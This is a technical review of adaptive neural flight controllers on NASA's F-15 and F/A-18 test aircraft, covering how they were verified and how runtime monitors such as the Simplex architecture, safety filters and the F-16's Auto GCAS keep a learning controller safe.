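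With the stabilator stuck 2 degrees from trim, the main cause of the distorted roll response was a weight in the pitch network that multiplied the roll command. The weight had grown to 0.33 because it reduced the unwanted pitching that followed a roll command. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes set it to zero in the model, the roll response looked normal again, but the unwanted pitching came back.

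Another weight could have corrected the problem without this drawback. In the roll network, the weight on the roll command had reached a size of only 0.15. In the model, raising it to its limit of 0.5 restored the desired roll response with no apparent downside. When the stabilator was stuck 4 degrees from trim, this weight had offset most of the harm, and Pilot B encountered no oscillation.

The learning rule did not raise the weight because the dead zone blocked its input. Holding formation mainly requires movements in pitch, so roll errors stayed small enough for the dead zone to remove them all, even during the oscillation that bothered the pilot. The dead zone had prevented needless learning on a healthy aircraft, but it was too large for one with a jammed tail.

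Burken and colleagues found that the dead zones within the roll network were also badly mismatched. One blocked almost all of its signal and another almost none, so some weights kept learning while others that should have changed with them stayed fixed.

### The improved network

The team flew an improved version, Generation 2a, in 2008. Burken and colleagues trace many of the earlier problems to the choice of inputs. One network input contained the output of the error-feedback controller, which came from the same errors as the learning signal. The two usually had the same sign, so their product tended to push the weight in one direction. The noisy one-state controller in the previous section drifted for a similar reason.

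Delay made this worse, because commands took four to five computing cycles, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to pass between the network and the flight computer. Whenever the pilot moved the stick, the delay produced an error that no value of the weight could remove, so the weight grew. The higher gain started an oscillation, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster. The team had used weight limits and large dead zones to contain this growth, so the blocked roll correction was partly a side effect of the inputs they had chosen.

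For Generation 2a, they removed the feedback controller's output from the network's inputs. This let them replace the many separate dead zones with one per axis, which in roll ignored errors below 2 degrees per second. They also added steady weight decay and gave the yaw network a learning signal based on sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft moves sideways through the air. Finally, they reduced the adaptation gain during large movements:

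Ĝ = G/(1 + xᵀ·R·x)

where x is the vector of network inputs and R sets how strongly large inputs slow the learning. Without this change, a gain high enough to learn from small errors could have destabilised the aircraft during aggressive manoeuvres.

Pilots banked the aircraft from side to side with the left stabilator stuck at trim. The largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with Generation 2, and 7 with Generation 2a. The average rating for fine tracking in formation was 4 without adaptation, 5 with Generation 2 and 3 with Generation 2a.

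That is a clear improvement over the earlier network, and it moved the average rating from Level 2 to Level 1. The evidence is still thin, since Burken and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need more pilot ratings. The team also made all the changes together, so it is unclear from the flights which ones mattered most. The F-15 made its last flight on 30 January 2009 (Bosworth, 2009, *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project Full Scale Flight Validation*).

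### Simpler controllers on an F/A-18

In 2009 NASA asked companies and universities what it should fly next. The replies favoured simple adaptive controllers that would be easier to verify, along with more study of how pilots interact with them. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, describe three designs that NASA built for an F/A-18 called the Full-scale Advanced Systems Testbed. Each added corrections in pitch and roll to a fixed controller based on dynamic inversion:

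- The basic controller had one effective adaptive gain per axis and a textbook adaptation law.
- The damped controller used the same gains, but slowed its learning during large movements and added Nguyen's optimal control modification.
- The disturbance controller added another adaptive term in each axis, which estimated outside disturbances such as an unwanted push in pitch when the aircraft rolled.

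The adaptive controllers NASA flew in 2011 had between two and four effective adaptive parameters, compared with 23 weights on the F-15. *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) reports that NASA completed ten research flights that year and achieved improvements similar to those on the F-15. However, the aircraft and failures were different, and nobody flew the designs side by side.

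The controllers were well suited to two of the failures tested in flight. One cut the aircraft's pitch damping by 80 per cent, and the other cut its roll damping by 117 per cent, so that any roll tended to speed up. All three controllers reduced the tracking error. They also improved the pilots' ratings for the initial, more aggressive part of each task, but the gains in fine tracking were smaller and less consistent.

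Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, tested failures that linked pitch and roll. In one, moving the stick sideways also commanded pitch. With the disturbance controller, all three pilots gave the same fine-tracking ratings as they gave the healthy aircraft. With a frozen left stabilator, the adaptive controllers greatly reduced the roll error, but the two pilots' ratings showed no clear trend, and one pilot rated all four configurations the same, including the fixed controller.

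### What the pilots noticed

Pilots cared about predictability as well as tracking error. With reduced pitch damping, both pilots complained that all three adaptive controllers were hard to predict. In one test, the damped controller brought the tracking error back to roughly the level of the healthy aircraft, but the pilot rated the handling worse, at 5 compared with 2 before the failure. He had been holding the stick and rudder against each other, which produced a steady roll error. The controller adapted to that error by making the roll axis less stable, and the nose moved in a figure of eight.

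The most severe oscillation happened with the damped controller and reduced roll damping. The F/A-18 was flying behind another aircraft, whose wingtip vortex pushed it steadily to one side. The adaptive gain started at exactly the value needed to cancel the failure. The steady roll error then drove the gain to zero, which restored the failure's full effect. About two seconds later, the gain was equal to its starting value but opposite in sign, which doubled the effect of the failure.

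Hanson and colleagues suggested filtering out steady roll signals before they reached the adaptation law, a method that had already worked in pitch. The pilot completed the task on a second attempt, though he may have flown it more gently.

Adding complexity could also worsen handling when nothing had failed. During a 2 g tracking task, the basic and damped controllers kept Level 1 handling, but the disturbance controller received a rating of 5 for acquiring the target. Its extra term responded to the pilot's own movements and altered his pitch commands, so he had to ease off and wait for the motion to die away.

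NASA encountered a related problem on the same aircraft in 2013, while testing the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket. Miller reports that, with a pilot steering, the controller worked well when the failure called for a lower gain. When the failure called for a higher gain, the pilot moved the stick more aggressively, and the controller treated this as unwanted vibration and lowered the gain further. The MH-96 on the X-15 had the same weakness.

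## How is a learning controller checked before and during flight?

NASA cleared the F-15's learning controller for flight mainly by limiting the harm a wrong command could do. Engineers tested the software thoroughly on the ground, but these tests could not show that the network would learn the right corrections in the air. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the project also tried to verify stability with Lyapunov methods, but the attempt was "not conclusive". Other methods examine the learning itself or check a mathematical certificate of safety while the system operates.

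### Ground tests of the F-15 controller

Because the network's computer had no backup, engineers assumed its commands could jump to their maximum at any moment. Burken and Larson note that a duplicated computer would have led to a different verification plan.

Larson and colleagues describe the checks on Generation 2a, the improved network that flew in 2008. The team wrote a formal test plan in which each requirement stated what the software "shall" do. Scripts supplied the inputs, which made the tests repeatable, and the test conductor and a witness both recorded whether each test passed or failed. After a failed test, the team wrote a discrepancy report and classed the problem as a required fix, a minor limitation, or a problem that a change of procedure could avoid. Some minor faults remained in the software that flew.

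The team could correct other faults without recompiling the software by using a new configuration file, which held settings such as gains, dead zones and weight limits. But a changed file could also alter a controller that had already passed its tests. The safety monitors had configuration files too. The flight computers recomputed a checksum for these files and locked out the research mode if it did not match.

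Engineers then checked whether the flight hardware reproduced the software's results. The network's developer supplied a test case with inputs and expected outputs. The team ran it on the original design, then on the computer code generated from that design, and finally on the flight processor, connected to simulated aircraft data buses. The last results never matched exactly, because the buses carried 64-bit numbers in 16 bits, so the team had to accept results within a tolerance. The team also compared an all-software simulation with one that included the real processor, using the same scripted stick and pedal movements in both. Such tests can show that the flight computer runs the design faithfully, but they can't show that the design learns well.

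Piloted simulation came closer to testing the learning. Pilots flew with each network in various manoeuvres and flight conditions, with and without simulated failures. They also felt the jolt when the network disconnected, and flew with faults injected into the system. The team judged all the results acceptable.

The structural tests simulated a hardover, in which the network suddenly commands full movement of a control surface and holds it there. Each run combined a demanding manoeuvre, such as a 4 g turn or a full roll, with a model of the loads on the airframe. Engineers inserted one hardover per run and moved it half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. An onboard limiter was supposed to disconnect the network before any load exceeded 80 per cent of the design limit. The remaining 20 per cent allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the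 adaptive algorithm.

If a run exceeded 80 per cent, the team flew that test condition only if the scripted stick movements had partly caused this and new runs with a pilot's recorded inputs stayed within the limit. This search is systematic but coarse, because the controller completed 40 computing cycles between insertion points.

All of this evidence depends on the accuracy of the simulation. To check this, Larson and colleagues fed the pilot's recorded movements from a flight with a jammed stabilator into the simulator. The simulated motion closely matched the real flight, and only the network's very small yaw command differed noticeably. But this check covered only one failure, and the earlier canard tests had shown that the real aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted.

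### The fixed limits and the floating limiter

The main flight computers, which had four redundant channels, ran the safety monitors 80 times a second. One monitor compared the aircraft's motion with fixed limits. For example, the angle of attack had to stay between −4 and 12 degrees, and the roll rate had to stay below 75 or 300 degrees per second, depending on the test. If any value went outside its limits, the computers returned control to the conventional control laws.

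With these limits, the monitor reacted too late. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. Neither response was acceptable. The pilots had asked that disconnecting the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

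The team therefore added a floating limiter, which monitored the network's command instead of the aircraft's response. The limiter placed a window around the command, and within that window the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed. The window continually shifted to re-centre on the command but moved much more slowly, so a command that kept going in one direction soon reached the edge.

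When the command reached the edge of the window, the limiter let it move only with the window's slow drift, stopped the network's learning and started a timer. If the command stayed at the edge until the timer ran out, the computers disconnected the network and faded to the conventional control laws over one second. A command outside a wider fixed range also disconnected the network.

The published settings show how much of a false command could get through. In pitch, the window size was 52 degrees per second squared, the timer ran for 0.1 seconds, and one of the drift rates was 90 degrees per second cubed. If the window extends 52 either side of its centre and a fault makes the command jump from 0 to 250, the limiter passes 52 at once and lets the output rise to 61 before it disconnects the network, so less than a quarter of the false command reaches the control laws.

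With this limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. Larson and colleagues also give results for hardovers in aircraft that already had a simulated failure:

| Simulated failure | Floating limiter | Peak vertical acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Load on forward fuselage, as share of design limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% |
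| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | On | 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |
| Left stabilator stuck at trim | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150% |
| Left stabilator stuck at trim | On | 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |

With this protection, pilots could not pull the stick back faster than the window drifted, but they could still fly normal manoeuvres such as steadily tightening turns. In a few simulated cases the limiter tripped when there was no hardover, either within a few cycles of switching on the network or during the manoeuvre. These false trips happened with the largest canard and stabilator failures, usually because the pitch command moved too fast for the window.

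The team worked around them by replacing the scripted stick movements with recordings of a real pilot, who compensated for the reduced stability. This made the tests more realistic, but the results also show that in the worst failures, the network stayed connected only if the pilot flew in a certain way. Burken and Larson count 14 times when the floating limiter disconnected the network, but they don't separate false trips from justified ones.

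The limiter's window had to be tight before a failure, looser for the three seconds after one began, and different again once the aircraft had settled. Engineers could tune the drift rates for each type and size of failure because the flight computer created the simulated failures. With real damage, the aircraft would have to detect and identify the failure before the limiter could use the right settings.

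Burken and Larson describe another monitor that estimated the loads at 40 places on the airframe and disconnected the network if any load exceeded its design limit. None of these monitors tested whether the network had learned anything useful. For instance, the roll oscillation in the first flights with a jammed stabilator came from weights within their permitted limits.

### Estimating confidence in the network

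NASA's Ames Research Center developed a confidence tool that estimates how reliable the network's output is at each moment. The tool assigns a probability distribution to the network's weights and uses that distribution to calculate an interval around the output. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested it on an F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet. The interval was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply after a canard failure, and narrowed again as the pilot's movements gave the network more data.

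Suppose a network with a single weight outputs w·x, but the true relationship is x². Engineers fit w to ten measurements taken at x = 1, each with a typical error of 0.1, so w is about 1, with an uncertainty of 0.1/√10, or about 0.03. At x = 2 the network's output is about 2, with an interval of roughly 0.13 either way, but the correct output is 4. The calculation assumes that the network has the right form, so the interval can be narrow even when the output is wrong, as can happen when the aircraft moves into new conditions.

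In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the tool cannot determine whether the network's weights are the best possible or only better than close alternatives. However, the tool needs only two tuning parameters, and engineers could use its output to start and stop learning. Jacklin and colleagues suggest that a modified version might guarantee a maximum network error, which would be a much stronger result than an estimate of confidence.

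*Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) shows small control errors when confidence is high after a 2-degree stabilator failure. That result covers only the pitch axis, but when pilots flew with the stabilator stuck 2 degrees from trim, the worst problem was in roll.

Gupta and colleagues also checked the result of learning by fitting a simple second-order model with a delay to the aircraft's simulated pitch response, which engineers can compare directly with military handling standards. The model fitted the healthy aircraft well, with a delay of 0.005 seconds. For the damaged aircraft with a fully trained network, the delay rose to 0.026 seconds, which is still small. But the model fitted less well, so the standard criteria are less dependable for the damaged aircraft, the case that adaptation is meant to handle.

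### Searching for instability

The control loop can be unstable even when confidence in the network's output is high. Because Lyapunov proofs have limits, Jacklin and colleagues conclude that only simulation could really test stability and convergence at that time, although it can never prove that no errors remain.

Two tools make the search for instability more systematic. The Automated Neural Flight Controller Test runs combinations of inputs and parameters that an engineer specifies, and scores each response. RASCLE varies the uncertain parameters in whichever direction reduces stability fastest, so it should find unstable regions in fewer runs than a random search. Both tools test a model of the aircraft before flight, and either may miss an instability.

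The programme's in-flight checks on stability were less direct. In 2006 slides, Jacklin proposed a health monitor to check whether the aircraft was still controllable, and called such monitoring "critically needed". On the F-15, engineers in the control room could watch the weights for each axis on live charts, where any value that exceeded one of the fixed limits turned red. But the safe range for a weight depends on the other weights and on the aircraft's condition, so a chart of the weights does not show how much stability margin is left.

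### Formal verification of the adaptation law

Formal verification aims to prove a property for every case the model allows, including cases nobody simulated. It works well for the logic that engages and disengages a controller, because this logic has a finite number of states. Jacklin reports that model checkers, programs that check every state, can handle about 10¹²⁰ states. A network's weights vary continuously, so checking an adaptation law needs another approach.

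In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari uses the solver QEPCAD to search for a Lyapunov-like function. There are infinitely many possible functions, so he limits the search to a template with a few unknown numbers. QEPCAD then searches for values of those numbers that make the proof hold for every state of the model.

He applied this to a direct adaptive controller of the same family as the F-15's. For each axis, the tracking error e and its accumulated total s obey

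de/dt = −Kₚ·e − Kᵢ·s + d and ds/dt = e

where Kₚ and Kᵢ are fixed gains, and d is the difference between the network's correction and the true effect of the damage. The template was V = e² + b·s², with b unknown. Tiwari's main result is that if d² never exceeds 1, then e² always returns to 1 or less, whatever the type of damage, the network's functions or its starting weights. The error may leave this range again, provided it comes back.

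One benefit of the method is that anyone can check the certificate without trusting the solver. Differentiating V gives

dV/dt = −2Kₚ·e² + 2(b − Kᵢ)·e·s + 2e·d

The middle term can become arbitrarily large unless b equals Kᵢ. The paper's gains give Kᵢ = 12.25 in roll, 6.25 in pitch and 4 in yaw, but the paper reports b = 10, so the published certificate does not hold for the published gains. Setting b equal to Kᵢ in each axis repairs the proof. V then decreases whenever |e| exceeds |d|/Kₚ, which is 0.20|d| in roll, 0.28|d| in pitch and 0.35|d| in yaw.

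The more serious limitation is that the proof assumes d stays small, which is what the network is meant to ensure. The adaptation law does not appear in the calculation, so the same proof would hold for any learning rule that met this assumption.

Tiwari includes the adaptation law in a separate analysis and proves that the weights stay bounded, but only if the damage and the network's input functions are both constant. He calls the second assumption strong. Those functions normally depend on quantities such as roll rate and pitch rate, which change whenever the aircraft manoeuvres.

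Tiwari also examined recursive least squares, a method that indirect controllers use to estimate the aircraft's parameters. If every measurement is perpendicular to the vector of true parameters, every output is zero, so an initial estimate of zero fits the data perfectly and never improves. With random variations of 0.1 per cent in the measurements, the estimate was still 10 per cent wrong after 10,000 steps. He found that the NASA model he was analysing supplied data very close to this extreme case of poor excitation. Multiplying the data by a large factor before the calculation sped up the learning.

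The method did not scale well. Tiwari writes that the automated tools of the time could fail on models with only five variables, and that QEPCAD was unreliable in practice. He could analyse the three axes only because the equations let him treat each axis separately.

### Checking neural certificates during operation

More recent methods train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A common type of certificate is a barrier function, which assigns every state a number whose sign separates the states the system may visit from the unsafe ones. If the controller never lets the number cross zero, the system stays safe.

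Training does not ensure that the certificate is correct, so it must be verified. According to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), exact methods can be difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. A simple grid shows why, since with ten points per variable, a six-variable system needs a million points, and each extra variable multiplies that by ten. A single path through the same space might need only about ten points.

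In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) describe a monitor that calculates, at each step, a region meant to contain every state the system could reach within a set time, and verifies the neural certificate only there. If the check fails, the monitor can trigger a backup. The paper proves that if the check passes, the certificate holds for that period, provided that the region does contain all those states and each check finishes before the next observation.

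They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, a system with six variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. The table compares it with a full check of the certificate before operation:

| Size of certificate network | Full check | Runs flagged, 4-second lookahead | Runs flagged, 20-second lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | Valid, after 50 s | 0 of 323 | 0 of 323 |
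| 4 layers of 8 | Valid, after 253 s | 0 of 323 | 0 of 323 |
| 8 layers of 16 | No answer after 2 hours | 5 of 323 | 164 of 323 |
| 16 layers of 16 | Invalid, after 6 s | 5 of 323 | 181 of 323 |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the control step. But the guarantee depends on the slowest check, and Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks take longer near the edge of the certified region.

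This monitor requires no information about the controller except the limits on its commands, so in principle it could supervise a controller whose weights were changing. But it predicts future states with a model of the system, and damage to an aircraft would make that model wrong.

Other monitors need no model of the system's dynamics. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) check whether the certificate's conditions hold at the states the system visits, and estimate how soon a violation might occur. They use the violations to retrain the controller and the certificate, and repeat this until the monitor finds no more. This made controllers safer in two simulated tasks, but they acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee correctness when the dynamics are unknown.

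Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, offer a statistical guarantee instead. For a system with random disturbances, a valid certificate B should not rise on average. Their monitor in effect bets that it will, and updates a score M after each step:

M(new) = M(old)·(1 + λ·(change in B))

The stake λ depends only on earlier data, and the score M starts at 1. If the certificate is valid, M does not increase on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 during a run is at most 5 per cent. An alarm at 20 is therefore good evidence that the certificate no longer holds. In simulations with valid certificates, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.9 per cent from any starting state.

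Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large pre-trained network. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm at an alarm reduced this to 19. The tests used a more sensitive setting, with a theoretical false-alarm limit of about 27 per cent, but no fault-free run raised an alarm. The monitor missed some of the fastest failures, in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. The theorem does not limit how many failures the monitor can miss.

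The controller and the certificate stayed fixed during each run, and any retraining happened between runs. The false-alarm proof accounts for the whole history of the run, so it could probably extend to a controller that learns continuously, but the experiments did not test one.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, come closest to verifying a change made in service. If a new obstacle appears after the controller is in use, their method draws a box around the obstacle, keeps the old controller and certificate outside the box, and builds a new certificate inside. It first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate network, a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller inside the box, and as a last resort retrains both there. It then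 checks that the system can cross the edge of the box safely in either direction.

The proof covers every state in the box, including those between the grid points the computer checks. It assumes known dynamics and a limit on how abruptly the system, controller and certificate can change from one state to the next. In tests on four small simulated systems, including a pendulum, the method handled all five new obstacles in each. The first repair took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and the next two took 11 to 86 seconds each. Retraining everything from scratch usually did not finish within two hours.

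Those times might suit a mining or inspection robot that can wait for a new certificate, but Jacklin and colleagues estimate that a learning system flying an aircraft may have only a few seconds to produce useful results. The repair method also assumes that the obstacles have changed while the system's own dynamics have not. When an aircraft loses part of its tail, its dynamics change instead.

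## Can a trusted backup make an unverified controller safe?

A trusted backup can keep a system safe whatever an unverified controller does, even if that controller changes its own weights in flight. The proof is short, but it assumes that the monitor has an accurate model of the system, the sensors are right, and the backup still works. Damage to an aircraft can undermine all three assumptions, and coping with damage is one of the main reasons for using an adaptive controller.

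### Upgrading a controller while it runs

This design, known as the Simplex architecture, was first developed to let engineers safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems without shutting them down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated controllers because a faulty upgrade could stop production. In one anecdote, a line manager refused a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the code had shut the process down.

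Running several copies of a controller and taking a majority vote did not make software upgrades safe. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the others outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority and the new software had a bug, the system failed. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Two controllers can back each other up without producing the same output, as long as both keep the plant within its limits. This also avoids Jacklin's objection to comparing the outputs of two learning programs.

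A Simplex system pairs an advanced controller that performs well but has not been fully verified with a simple, verified backup. A monitor selects which one controls the plant. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted bugs. According to Sha and colleagues, the audience's changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, applied the method to a plasma process that deposits thin films. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

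### The recoverable set

The monitor cannot wait until the system reaches a safety limit, because a moving vehicle takes time to stop or turn. It has to switch while the backup can still prevent the accident. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set R as the largest set of states with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If the system is in R and the backup chooses the command, the next state is also in R.

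The safety argument is an induction over the monitor's decisions. Suppose the system is in R at some step. The monitor predicts the state that the advanced controller's command would produce. If that state is in R, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it sends the backup's command, which by the second property leads to a state in R. The next state is in R either way, so a system that starts in R never leaves it and never becomes unsafe.

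This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers therefore do not have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. The same reasoning covers a network that keeps learning in flight, like the one on NASA's F-15, whereas the stability proofs described earlier apply only to particular adaptation laws.

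The argument does not show that the system will do anything useful, since it would also hold for a monitor that always chose the backup. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the method should add to engineers' confidence in the advanced controller but cannot entirely replace that confidence.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall at 10 m/s. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The backup brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so from 10 m/s the vehicle needs 10 metres.

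A monitor that waits until the wall is 10 metres away may be too late, because the advanced controller could accelerate until the next check. In that 0.1 seconds the vehicle would travel 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s. The monitor must therefore reject full acceleration if the distance to the wall is less than

1.01 + 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 11.41 metres

If the controller asks only to hold its speed, 11 metres is enough.

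At 11.5 metres, the monitor allows full acceleration. At the next check, the vehicle is 10.49 metres from the wall and travelling at 10.2 m/s. Another 0.1 seconds of acceleration would make a collision unavoidable, so the monitor switches to the backup, and the vehicle stops 9 centimetres short of the wall.

The prediction is essential because a monitor that checked only the current state would allow full acceleration 10.05 metres from the wall, where the vehicle could still stop in time. By the next check, the vehicle would be 9.04 metres away and would hit the wall at 3.7 m/s even with full braking.

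For this vehicle, a formula describes the whole recoverable set. Aircraft have many more variables, and the available methods for computing the set often fail to scale or find only a small part of it. The usual alternative is to simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that the vehicle stays safe. The simulation has to end in a state that the vehicle can maintain indefinitely, such as a car being parked or an aeroplane flying in a circle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulation can be more sensitive to noise.

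### Adjusting the command instead of switching

Repeated switching between controllers, known as chatter, can wear out actuators and alarm passengers. Suppose the monitor in the wall example returns control as soon as its test passes, and the advanced controller always commands full acceleration. After braking to 0.2 m/s, the vehicle would lurch forward four times and stop 2 millimetres from the wall. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which returns control only after the system has moved well inside the recoverable set.

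A safety filter avoids the abrupt switch by changing the advanced controller's command as little as possible. The most common type uses a control barrier function h, a barrier function of the kind described earlier, with positive values inside the safe set. At each moment the filter chooses the command u closest to the one requested, subject to

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where the positive number α sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. At the edge itself, h is zero and may not fall any further.

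For the vehicle, h can be the distance D to the wall minus the stopping distance, or D − v²/10. The condition then limits the acceleration to

u ≤ 5·(α·h/v − 1)

The table shows the acceleration that each method allows at 10 m/s when the advanced controller asks for 2 m/s². Negative values mean braking:

| Distance to wall | Simplex | Filter with α = 1 per second | Filter with α = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
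| 24 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 m | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 m | 2 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 12 m | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 11 m | −5 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With α = 1, the filter starts to intervene at 24 metres and increases the braking gradually. With α = 5, it does not intervene until 12.8 metres and then has to increase the braking more sharply. The formula assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, so a computer that updates it ten times a second needs a small extra buffer.

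The filter's guarantee depends on finding a function h for which a safe command always exists within the actuators' limits. Hobbs and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a large enough safe set. In principle, the filter does not need a backup controller, but they recommend one in case the computer fails to find a solution. NASA's floating limiter on the F-15 combined the two approaches, restricting the network's command first and disconnecting the network only if that was not enough.

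### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in the autumn of 2014, applies the Simplex idea with a human pilot as the advanced controller. The computer continually simulates a recovery manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

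In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called for a recovery three times. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance.

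Needless recoveries were a particular concern. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would become impossible. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so the system would interrupt only pilots who were not responding.

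Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS is 98 per cent reliable and that knowing this figure increased test pilots' trust in it. The 2016 rescue is strong evidence that a simple, predictable backup can take control from an incapacitated pilot in time, but it is weaker evidence for adaptive flight control, because the aircraft was undamaged and the recovery manoeuvre worked as designed. Auto GCAS also does not activate if a supporting subsystem has failed.

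### A standard for bounding complex functions

Work on Simplex also led to ASTM International's standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. It describes how to limit the behaviour of a function too complex to verify in the usual way, by surrounding it with monitors and recovery functions. Hobbs and colleagues present this design as a near-term route to certification. The first version of the standard followed the Simplex architecture, and the second also allowed filters that adjust the command. F3269 is an industry standard, so following it does not by itself certify an aircraft.

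The standard allows for several recovery functions, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Two may need to act at once. A network of separate monitors can deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, but the aircraft might then climb away from the ground into forbidden airspace. A single integrated monitor could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, though Hobbs and colleagues say this greatly increases cost and development time.

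### Checking the backup's plan during operation

The original Simplex design requires engineers to prove before operation that the backup is safe, which can be very difficult for a complex system. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by having the monitor check each of the backup's plans during operation.

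The advanced controller proposes its next command, and the backup adds a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole plan and accepts it only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command continued forever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the monitor rejects the plan or runs out of time, the system follows the next command of the stored plan.

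The proof is again by induction. The system starts with a safe plan in memory, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has one to follow. It therefore stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, as long as the monitor and its model are correct.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. Their backup used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, and compression had made them less exact. The monitor required the aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart:

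| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the smaller separation is an improvement, because the networks alone had caused much larger detours than necessary. With 15, the aircraft flew a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

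The proof applies to the simulated aircraft, whose movements the monitor could predict exactly. A gust of wind would erase the half-foot margin, although 1,500 feet is three times the distance that usually defines a near mid-air collision. Real use would also need faster code or more processors. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so in the two seconds allowed for each decision, the monitor could simulate about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft one after another. A 90-degree turn at the networks' fastest rate takes 30 seconds.

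In a separate test, Mehmood and colleagues placed 12 simulated robots on a circle and sent each to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot reached its target. They also made the monitor account for sensor errors and small disturbances in a group of seven robots by calculating every position the robots might reach, which took about two milliseconds. That calculation relied on the robots' simple linear equations, and the same kind of calculation can be far too slow for a complex aircraft model.

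### Returning control and retraining the network

In the early Simplex designs, the advanced controller stayed off after a mistake until somebody switched it back on. Neural Simplex retrains the neural network while the backup controls the plant, then returns control to the network automatically. During retraining, the network continues to propose commands. A simulation predicts the result of each one, and the learning algorithm penalises any that would take the plant out of the recoverable set.

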